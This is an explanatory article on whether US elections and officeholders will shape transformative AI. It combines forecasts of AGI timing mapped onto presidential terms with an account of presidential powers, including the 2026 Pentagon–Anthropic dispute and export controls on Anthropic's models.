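# Will elections and officeholders decide the future of transformative AI?

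## What does it mean to say that elections will decide the future of AI?

Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some commentators think its course depends on who governs while companies are building it, and therefore on a few elections, especially US presidential elections. Others think the companies, the rivalry between states or the speed of the technology will determine its course whoever wins. The dispute is hard to follow, partly because people can mean different things when they say that an election "decides" the future of AI.

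### The terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the rough definition above and then a more detailed one, under which AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

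- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives a change on that scale.
- It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages.
- It drives the change itself, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

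Political commentators more often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be broader. A system that sped up science enormously but was poor at most other work would be transformative without being AGI.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that people took it for something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than they did during the Black Death or either world war. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of the term and finds all of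 them somewhat ambiguous.

Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, people may recognise the change only once it is well advanced. Muehlhauser makes the related point that the impact could be more or less locked in before it has fully arrived. The years that matter for elections are therefore those when companies and governments are developing transformative AI and the main decisions about it are still open. Executive office means the post that directs a government's administration, such as president or prime minister. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Most frontier developers are in the United States, which is why the American presidency dominates the discussion.

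### Who holds power over AI in the United States

A US president controls only part of the government's power over AI. The president directs the federal agencies, often by executive order, a written instruction that a later president can revoke. Only Congress can pass federal statutes and approve federal spending, and agreement is harder under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and another controls one or both chambers. If somebody sues, the courts decide whether an order or a statute is lawful. The states write their own laws, but Congress can override them with federal law on the same subject, which is called federal preemption.

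By the 2024 election, presidents had made most national AI policy. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* described federal policy as resting mainly on three executive orders, two from Donald Trump's first term and one from Joe Biden, while Congress had passed no comprehensive law. Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report to the Department of Commerce on their most powerful models. States were also considering their own rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI developers, in September 2024, but later signed what Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, calls the country's first regulation of frontier models. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 alone. In March 2026 the White House published a policy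 framework that sought to preempt state rules.

### How strong the claim is

The strongest form of the claim is that once we know who won the election, we know more or less how transformative AI will turn out. A more moderate form is that the same outcomes remain possible under either winner, but with very different probabilities. The weakest form is that the election result is one influence among many, alongside company decisions, the supply of chips, Chinese policy and luck.

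These possibilities differ in how much the chance of a good outcome would change if the other candidate were in office and everything else were the same. If it would go from nearly zero to nearly certain, the election decides the outcome. A change from 50 to 65 percent would be a large shift in the odds, while a change of less than one percentage point would make the election one influence among many.

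Few people dispute the weak form, since presidents do sign orders that companies have to obey. The strong form is hard to defend because it leaves no room for Congress, later presidents or other countries to change the outcome. Headlines often suggest the strong form anyway. According to Scientific American's title, the next president will "determine" the future of AI, but the article makes a narrower claim. It predicts that either winner would keep export controls on chips, and that the candidates would differ mainly in how far they would go to protect individuals from harm.

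That leaves the moderate form, where most of the disagreement lies. Its phrase "a great deal" has no natural threshold, and how much a shift in the odds matters depends on the outcome at stake. When that outcome is a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, a shift of two percentage points could outweigh everything else on the ballot. Somebody could therefore think the president has a fairly minor influence on AI and still think AI is the most important issue in the election.

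### The premises

An argument for either of the stronger forms needs five premises. Each of them faces one main doubt.

1. *The decisive choices fall within a foreseeable term of office.* Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and forecasts spread over decades while a presidential term lasts four years. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds the excitement about AGI itself a reason for suspicion, and remarks that definitions of it are "all over the map".
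2. *The officeholder can act on those choices.* The companies may be the ones who make them. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) expected industry to remain the "pivotal force" in American AI, and pointed out that companies' safety reports under Biden's order went to a commerce secretary who had herself said that she was not a regulator.
3. *Rival candidates would choose differently.* Business interests, national security and competition with China press on every president, and may push any winner in much the same direction.
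4. *The choice takes effect in time and lasts.* Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, a tendency known as the pacing problem. Even a timely order may not survive the next president.
5. *Elections still determine who holds office.* China, the main rival of the United States in AI, does not choose its national leaders in competitive elections. An incumbent with command of very capable AI might also manage to stay in power without winning one.

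None of these premises requires people to vote on AI. Voters can have a view on an issue but give it little weight, or salience, when they choose a candidate. Chatham House cited polling from 2024 in which a majority of Americans preferred safety standards to all-out development, yet McGuire calls AI policy a "total nonfactor" in that year's presidential election. An election could therefore decide a good deal about AI even if hardly any voters had AI in mind, but it would then be odd to say that the *voters* had decided it.

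### A simple model

A rough formula makes the argument easier to examine:

effect of one election = p × d × c

In this formula, p is the chance that the decisive choices fall in the term that the election fills, d is the chance that the rival would choose differently, and c is the chance that the choice takes effect and alters the outcome. c depends on both what the officeholder is able to do and whether it lasts. The product of the three is the chance that a different election result would have led to a different outcome for transformative AI. The formula applies only if the election determines who governs.

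The factors multiply because all three conditions have to hold together, and a product of chances can never exceed its smallest factor. If there is only a 5 percent chance that the rival would choose differently, the effect of the election is at most 5 percent, even if the decisive choices are certain to fall in that term. Three factors of one half give only one eighth. A good argument for a single factor therefore shows less than it seems to. For example, evidence that AGI will arrive before the next inauguration supports a high p, but not a high d or c.

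The formula is too simple in several ways, the worst being that its factors are not independent. Multiplying them is exact only if one estimates d assuming that the decisive choices fall in the term, and c assuming both this and that the rival would choose differently. Estimating each factor separately can lead to large errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm term and a crisis term are equally likely, and that the decisive choices fall within the term either way. In the calm term, the candidates differ a lot (d = 0.8), but Congress, courts and companies block or weaken most of what a president tries (c = 0.1). In the crisis term, any president would do much the same (d = 0.2) and would mostly get their way (c = 0.9). Across the two cases, d and c each average 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. Multiplying d by c within each case gives 0.08 and 0.18, which average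 0.13, about half as much. Multiplying the averages can also give too low a result, because a president with strong views on AI might both differ more from the rival and push harder to get results, making d and c rise together.

Timing also affects c. If transformative AI is close, p for the present term goes up, but any rule has less time to take effect.

More than one election can matter, because in practice choices build on one another. A president who approves data centres or appoints judges changes the options open to the next president, so an election can affect what happens in later terms. If all the decisive choices instead fell in one term, the values of p for every term, past and future, could add up to no more than 1, and anyone who raised the figure for 2028 would have to lower it for another term. Elections for Congress, for governor and in other countries also count. Newsom,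 for example, used his powers as governor both for his veto and for his later signature.

The product leaves out how large the difference would be and whether it would be for the better. It also doesn't measure what a voter or donor could achieve, which depends on how close the race is. In 2000, for example, a margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the presidency.

### Who has made the claim, and who doubts it

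The claim spread during the 2024 campaign, when people who wanted opposite AI policies agreed that the presidency mattered. Kamala Harris's mention of AI in the 10 September debate was the first by a candidate in a general-election presidential debate, according to Scientific American. Later that month Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, argued in *Foreign Policy* that the next presidential term could be the most consequential of our lifetime because AGI was imminent, as InvestorPlace's *Our “Leaders” Aren’t Talking About AGI, but We Have To* reported. The columnist Thomas Friedman expected AGI within four years and thought only Harris was fit to assemble a global coalition to govern it, in a piece the Oman Observer ran as *A Harris presidency Is the only way to stay ahead of AI*. Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen instead backed Trump's plans to keep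 AI regulation to a minimum, as Chatham House noted.

After Trump won, some commentary came close to the strongest form of the claim. Axios' *Trump win gives young AI a ticket to run wild* (2024) suggested that the election "could prove the last time the public gets to weigh in" on how the technology develops. It also judged that repealing Biden's order would be largely moot because much of the work it required was already under way, which is a reason to give that choice a low c. Brookings' *AI policy directions in the new Trump administration* (2024) was more measured, and said the new president and the Republican Congress were in a "powerful position" to chart the American approach. Firstpost's *AI Singularity might take place under Trump presidency, AI experts are worried* (2024) reported that Steven Heidel, an OpenAI employee, had mused that Trump might become known as the "AGI president".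 It added that AGI would have to arrive within four years, which even the investor Peter Thiel doubted.

In March 2025 the *New York Times* published Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, under the title "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan thought transformative AI likely before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. It would then arrive during the presidential term that ends in January 2029 or early in the next one, with the build-up starting earlier. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI would matter enormously but objected that Klein was far too sure it was near. Buchanan's forecast and Marcus's objection both concern p. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the same interview and argues that, under both Biden and Trump, the US government acted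 as "chief enabler" of American firms in the race to AGI, a claim that bears on d.

Chatham House had raised much the same doubt just before the vote. It expected both candidates to seek American supremacy in AI but to differ over the means, including energy regulation, antitrust and the migration of skilled workers. Whether that makes d small depends on which choices prove decisive. The candidates may have been close on the pace of the race, but they were further apart on the rules for developers, since Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order on his first day.

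Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, raises a more sweeping doubt. Its post "The future of AI is already written" claims that agents able to replace human labour entirely "will inevitably be created". If so, d and c are close to zero for every election, at least for whether such systems get built. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied that people can still influence which technologies come first. Even if Mechanize is right, a president might affect how safely the systems arrive and who profits from them.

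By 2026 attention had moved to the next presidential race. McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of 2028, and Gardels expects the first "AI election". They claim that AI will shape the election, which reverses the 2024 claim and could be true even if that claim is false. Voters might choose a president based on AI policy in November 2028 after companies and the previous administration had already made the most important choices.

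## Who will be in office when transformative AI arrives?

Estimating p, the chance that the decisive choices fall in a given term, requires comparing forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive with the electoral calendar. The calendar is nearly certain, but the forecasts differ by decades.

### The electoral calendar

Donald Trump's second term ends on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from being elected president again. Whoever wins in November 2028 will govern until 20 January 2033, the winner in 2032 until January 2037, and the winner in 2036 until January 2041. The midterm elections of November 2026 will decide who controls Congress for the rest of Trump's term.

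Xi Jinping leads China as general secretary of the Communist Party. The party's five-yearly congress next meets in 2027, when it will choose the Central Committee that appoints the general secretary. No rule limits how long Xi can serve, so he could outlast several US presidents. In France, Emmanuel Macron must step down in May 2027 after two consecutive terms, and voters will choose his successor that spring. Labour has governed the United Kingdom since July 2024 and must face a general election by 15 August 2029. It could replace the prime minister without an election by changing its leader.

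If transformative AI arrived in 2030, the United States and France would have different presidents than they do today, while China might well have the same leader.

### The forecasts

The earliest dates come from the developers. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to clarify what that means and puts the chance of it happening by then at around 6 percent. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it restated in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. Both dates fall within Trump's term. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, notes that company leaders have a motive to hype their work and have been too optimistic in the past, but that they also have the best view of the next models and have been among the most accurate about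 recent progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the median forecasts, the dates by which each forecaster thought this was as likely as not to have happened, as mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for his colleague Eli Lifland. In August 2026 the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly. A third member, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035.

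The project's simplest method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, and the method assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

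The starting value is the weak point. The project cites a study that found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR, the organisation that ran the study and measures what AI systems can do, thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. But with a starting value of 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029, four months after the next president takes office. The project found that two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of task that AI can complete, gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same three people chose the parameters for all the methods and admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

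METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, while the project's model at the time had 33. It also reports that changing one of those 33 parameters, which controls whether progress on task length speeds up over time, could move the larger model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Metaculus, a forecasting site open to the public, asks about two kinds of general AI. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the "weakly general" kind has to pass four tests:

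- convince judges in a conversation that it is the human
- score at least 90 percent on a set of language questions that require knowledge of the world
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

In autumn 2026 the median forecast for this was 3 September 2027. For the "first general AI system", which must also have robotic skills, it was 8 November 2030. The forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of such a system by March 2028 and a 75 percent chance by October 2036.

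Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, gives the slowest of the new forecasts. It counts a commercially available system as AGI if the system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

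### Why the dates differ

Much of the gap between forecasts arises because they are about different events. An AI might replace every software engineer at OpenAI and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant at their work. 80,000 Hours points out that the Metaculus definition of general AI is too strict because it requires robotics, which is lagging, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Small changes of wording can also change forecasts a lot. In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans, but only a 20 percent chance by 2079 that it could automate every occupation. These answers seem inconsistent, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

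The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This makes its dates awkward to use for p. If a president can delay transformative AI, the arrival date depends partly on who wins the election, and a forecast that assumes no government delay leaves out that effect.

The forecasters also differ, as Metaculus seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, using the same definition of general AI as Metaculus, gave a 25 percent chance that it would arrive by 2048. By February 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave the same chance that it would arrive by 2029. Some of this gap reflects developments between the two forecasts, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out.

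The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be too cautious, at least about the near future. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, though progress on software tasks is weaker evidence of when AI will outperform professionals in every occupation.

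The average of all these medians would not be a forecast of any event. The midpoint between an automated coder in 2028 and the panel's AGI in 2050 is 2039, which neither group gave as its median for either event. Adding medians can also mislead. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the site's median for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before its median for the first general AI system. The questions have different definitions and different forecasters, and the median of a sum is not necessarily the sum of the medians. Even when two groups forecast the same event, it is better to average the probabilities they give for each date than to average their medians.

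### The probability for each presidential term

A median and two quartiles are enough to estimate a rough probability for each term, if one assumes a shape for the distribution. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice for the time until an event because it starts at zero and has a long tail of late dates.

Take the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system. Counted from 1 October 2026, the median is 4.1 years away and the quartiles are about 1.5 and 10 years away. On a logarithmic scale the median is 1.41, the lower quartile is 1.02 below it and the upper quartile 0.89 above. A lognormal distribution needs those two distances to be equal, so the fit is only approximate, and their average is 0.96. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.674 standard deviations from the middle, which gives a standard deviation of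 0.96 / 0.674, or about 1.42. The chance that the system arrives within t years is then

P(t) = Φ((ln t − 1.41) / 1.42)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The next inauguration is 2.3 years away, so P is Φ(−0.41), or 34 percent. The one after that is 6.3 years away, and P is 62 percent. The chance of arrival between the two is the difference, 28 percent.

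The expert panel's forecast works the same way, with a median of about 24 years and a standard deviation of 0.82. Each result must also be multiplied by 0.8, because the median expert gives a 20 percent chance that the panel will not agree AGI exists before 2100.

The same method works for older Metaculus forecasts. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By October 2025 it had moved to June 2033, according to the page for its companion question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

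The percentages below are arithmetic from the published medians and quartiles. None of the forecasters published them.

| Forecast | Before 20 Jan 2029 | Jan 2029 to Jan 2033 | Jan 2033 to Jan 2037 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 43 | 18 | 10 | 29 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 27 | 21 | 12 | 39 |
| Metaculus, autumn 2026 | 34 | 28 | 12 | 26 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | under 1 | 4 | 8 | 88 |

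In the latest Metaculus forecast, the first general AI system is more likely to arrive in the current presidential term than in any other single term, although the median arrival date falls in the next one. The winner of the 2028 election has a 28 percent chance of being in office when it arrives, compared with 4 percent in the expert panel's forecast, which uses a different definition.

The 4 percent figure is the less certain one, because it depends on the shape of the curve far below the lower quartile. A different curve could easily double it. But with a lower quartile of 2039 and a 20 percent chance of no agreement this century, the probability before 2039 can't be more than about 20 percent under any curve.

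Metaculus's median forecast moved three years later and then more than two years earlier within about 20 months. The chance of arrival during the 2029 to 2033 term changed less, from 18 to 28 percent, because the forecast is spread over so many years that shifting it moves only part of the probability into or out of any four-year window.

Neither forecast is of transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it, by its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer when it asked experts where AI would rank by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 24 percent chance of reaching level 9 and an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10. The combined chance is 35 percent, or roughly 10 percent for each four-year term if spread evenly. That is well above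 what the same panel's AGI forecast implies for those years. Both forecasts could be right, because AI could change society as much as agriculture did without outperforming professionals in every occupation.

### Choices that come before arrival

The president in office when transformative AI arrives may have little left to decide, because factories, security systems, laws and treaties all take years to put in place. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, during Trump's first term. Joe Biden signed the law that subsidised it in 2022, and mass production began at the end of 2024, just before he left office. A president who wants frontier developers to protect their models from foreign spies has to start before the models are worth stealing. Export controls on chips also work slowly, because a rival can keep using the chips it already has.

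To estimate p, we therefore need the date of the decisive choices, which may be well before transformative AI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that they come two years earlier. On the latest Metaculus forecast, the chance that they fall before January 2029 then rises from 34 to 51 percent, and the chance that they fall in the 2029 to 2033 term drops from 28 to 18 percent. The 51 percent includes a 31 percent chance that they have already been made. On the expert panel's forecast, the chance for the 2029 to 2033 term rises from 4 to about 7 percent. Allowing for early choices thus makes the 2028 election less important if transformative AI is close and more important if it is far off.

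Early choices can also change when transformative AI arrives. In an interview, Kokotajlo discusses his team's AI 2040 scenario and how the United States and China could agree to slow development (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A president who signed such an agreement might be out of office when superintelligence arrived, but would still have done more to shape it than the president in office at the time.

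### Takeoff within one term or across several

The calculation so far has treated arrival as a single day, but it would be a period, often called the takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Metaculus forecasters put the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence at 28 months, with quartiles of 8 and 117 months (nearly ten years).

If a takeoff lasts L months and is equally likely to begin at any point in a four-year term, the chance that it ends within that term is 1 − L/48. That chance is about 82 percent for the lower-quartile length and 41 percent for the median. A takeoff of 117 months would span two or three inaugurations.

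The AI Futures Project changed its model in August to account for the time companies need to train a new system before they can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gave a 25 percent chance that, because of hidden bottlenecks, it would take at least six months to get from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought that automating chip design and production would make it quite unlikely that this step would take more than five years. If he is right, a takeoff would usually involve one or two presidents, and seldom three.

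In a fast takeoff, a single president would face nearly all the remaining decisions, probably with advisers and agency heads chosen before anyone knew the takeoff was coming. Voters could judge the result only afterwards. The election that put this president in office would matter a great deal, but hardly anyone could have known that at the time.

A slow takeoff would give voters a chance to react. They could see what the first president did about unemployment or a dangerous model and elect someone with a different policy, and Congress might change hands several times. More elections would affect the outcome, but each would have less influence because later officeholders could reverse much of what it led to. Some choices would still be hard to reverse, such as letting other countries obtain a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The 2028 election would fall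 in the middle of a 28-month takeoff that began in September 2027, and the new president would have to deal with whatever the previous one had allowed.

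## What can a US president do about AI without Congress?

A president facing a takeoff could not count on Congress to pass a law in time. The chance that a president's choice takes effect and alters the outcome (c in the model above) would then depend mainly on powers the president already has. Congress granted most of these powers long before frontier models existed. In 2026 the Trump administration used several of them against Anthropic, and the results are better evidence of their reach than the legal debate alone.

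### Where the powers come from

A president has no general power to regulate companies and needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute for every order. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was unlawful. Lawyers still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a concurring opinion. Under it, a president has the most power when Congress has authorised the action, an uncertain amount when Congress has been silent, and the least when the action goes against the will of Congress. Truman's order fell into the last category because Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

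On this test, limits on selling AI chips to China are legally secure because a statute plainly covers them, while a president who seized an AI company without a statute would probably lose in court. Most real disputes are less clear, because officials are applying an old statute to something Congress did not foresee. The Supreme Court has made it harder for them to do this. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, rather than defer to any reasonable reading by the agency as they had before. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), six justices held that an emergency power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. But judges usually defer more to presidents on national security, which presidents have mostly cited when acting on AI.

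### The Defense Production Act

Congress first passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, and has since repeatedly broadened what counts as "national defense" under it. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from the Biden years, reviews eleven kinds of authority that the government might use to track and license frontier models. It ranks this act as the most useful, although it concludes that a full licensing system would need a new law. Three parts of the act are still in force:

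- Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of their other work. Its text also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III provides subsidies, loans and purchases to build up industrial capacity.
- Title VII lets the president demand information from companies. It also protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved.

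Biden used the information power in his executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Companies training the largest models, at first those that used more than 10^26 computing operations, had to report on their training and security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Opponents argued that Biden was using an act about production to impose restrictions. LawAI's author found this argument unconvincing but thought the use unusual, because the Commerce Department had mostly used the power for one-off industry surveys, while Biden's order required reports indefinitely. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question.

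Title I could go much further. LawAI suggests the government might allocate chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or order others to prioritise different work over potentially dangerous models. Either would amount to a partial licence for training. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used Title I to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict production. Title III is legally safer but has little funding. The Defense Department's award for N95 masks in April 2020 was $133 million, while a single frontier data centre costs billions.

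The provision on voluntary agreements may be the most underrated part. With the president's approval, willing frontier developers could agree on common safety standards, or even a pause in larger training runs, and have a defence if sued for collusion.

The act is also temporary. In 2019 Congress extended it until September 2025, so presidents can rely on it only as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

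### Export controls and emergency economic powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence to export goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private "is-informed letter", which avoids the public consultation that a new rule normally needs.

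Since October 2022 the department has used these powers to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Presidents can loosen the controls as easily as they tighten them. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

Controls on the models themselves are newer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounts that Trump's Commerce Department said in May it would rescind the rule because the rule would have stifled innovation. Even if the rule were restored, a president would struggle to use the regulations against a developer who publishes a model's weights, because they generally do not cover software that anyone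 can obtain freely.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Biden used the act to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. In 2024, his officials also relied on it to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models, but they never finalized the rule.

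This act is hard to use against a purely American company, because the threat it addresses must come mostly from abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers. In 2020 that exception helped TikTok block Trump's first attempt to ban it. The 2026 tariff ruling is another reason to doubt that judges would read the act broadly.

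### Contracts, secrecy, appointments and diplomacy

The government can choose which AI it buys and on what terms. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered federal agencies not to use models that he considered ideologically biased. A company can refuse such terms if it is willing to lose the business. Supply-chain laws are more forceful. They let officials exclude a supplier through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems, and also require contractors to exclude it from their government work.

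Classification gives a president limited control over AI. Presidents can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, but this normally excludes a model that a company developed with its own money. The exceptions are narrow. Nuclear weapons designs are secret by law, whoever writes them, and the government can order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. A president has more influence through security clearances, which companies and their staff need for classified work. The government can also keep its own tests of AI models secret, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

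How officials use these powers depends partly on whom the president appoints. The Senate has to confirm the heads of most agencies, but a president can fill many posts with acting officials for months. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several independent commissions while they challenged their dismissals in court. A president who could dismiss commissioners at will would gain influence over bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission. LawAI counts the commission's consumer-protection powers among the promising tools for overseeing AI.

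A president can also negotiate with other governments. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement needed no vote in Congress because it was not legally binding. A treaty would need approval from two thirds of the Senate, and a president cannot use a nonbinding agreement with China to impose new duties on American companies.

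### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with clearance for confidential military work, according to the German broadcaster DW. Its contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. Anthropic refused to drop the limits.

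According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth then acted against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March. They designated it a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military". That ban was much broader than the certification DW describes, which only required contractors to confirm that they did not use Anthropic's models in their government work. The ban could have threatened Anthropic's survival, because the companies that supply its computing power, such as Amazon, are defence contractors.

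Anthropic sued in two courts, because challenges under one of the procurement laws go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In late March, according to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the California court temporarily blocked the measures and called them "Orwellian". In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing while the case went on. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

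On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising its views on the use of AI (Fortune, 2026). In her order, she called the administration's record of its reasons "slim". NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

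The government is free to stop buying from a company that won't accept its terms. It lost because it also tried to punish the company. A future administration that documented a real security risk might do better.

### The June order and the controls on Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the White House began considering how to see such models before others did. By early May the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

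Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides.
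3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order describes the framework as voluntary and rules out using it to create any mandatory licence. Quartz reported that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, found the order "underwhelming" and thought it continued a "wild west" approach.

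Ten days later the government went much further. On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreigner inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 was a related model that Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

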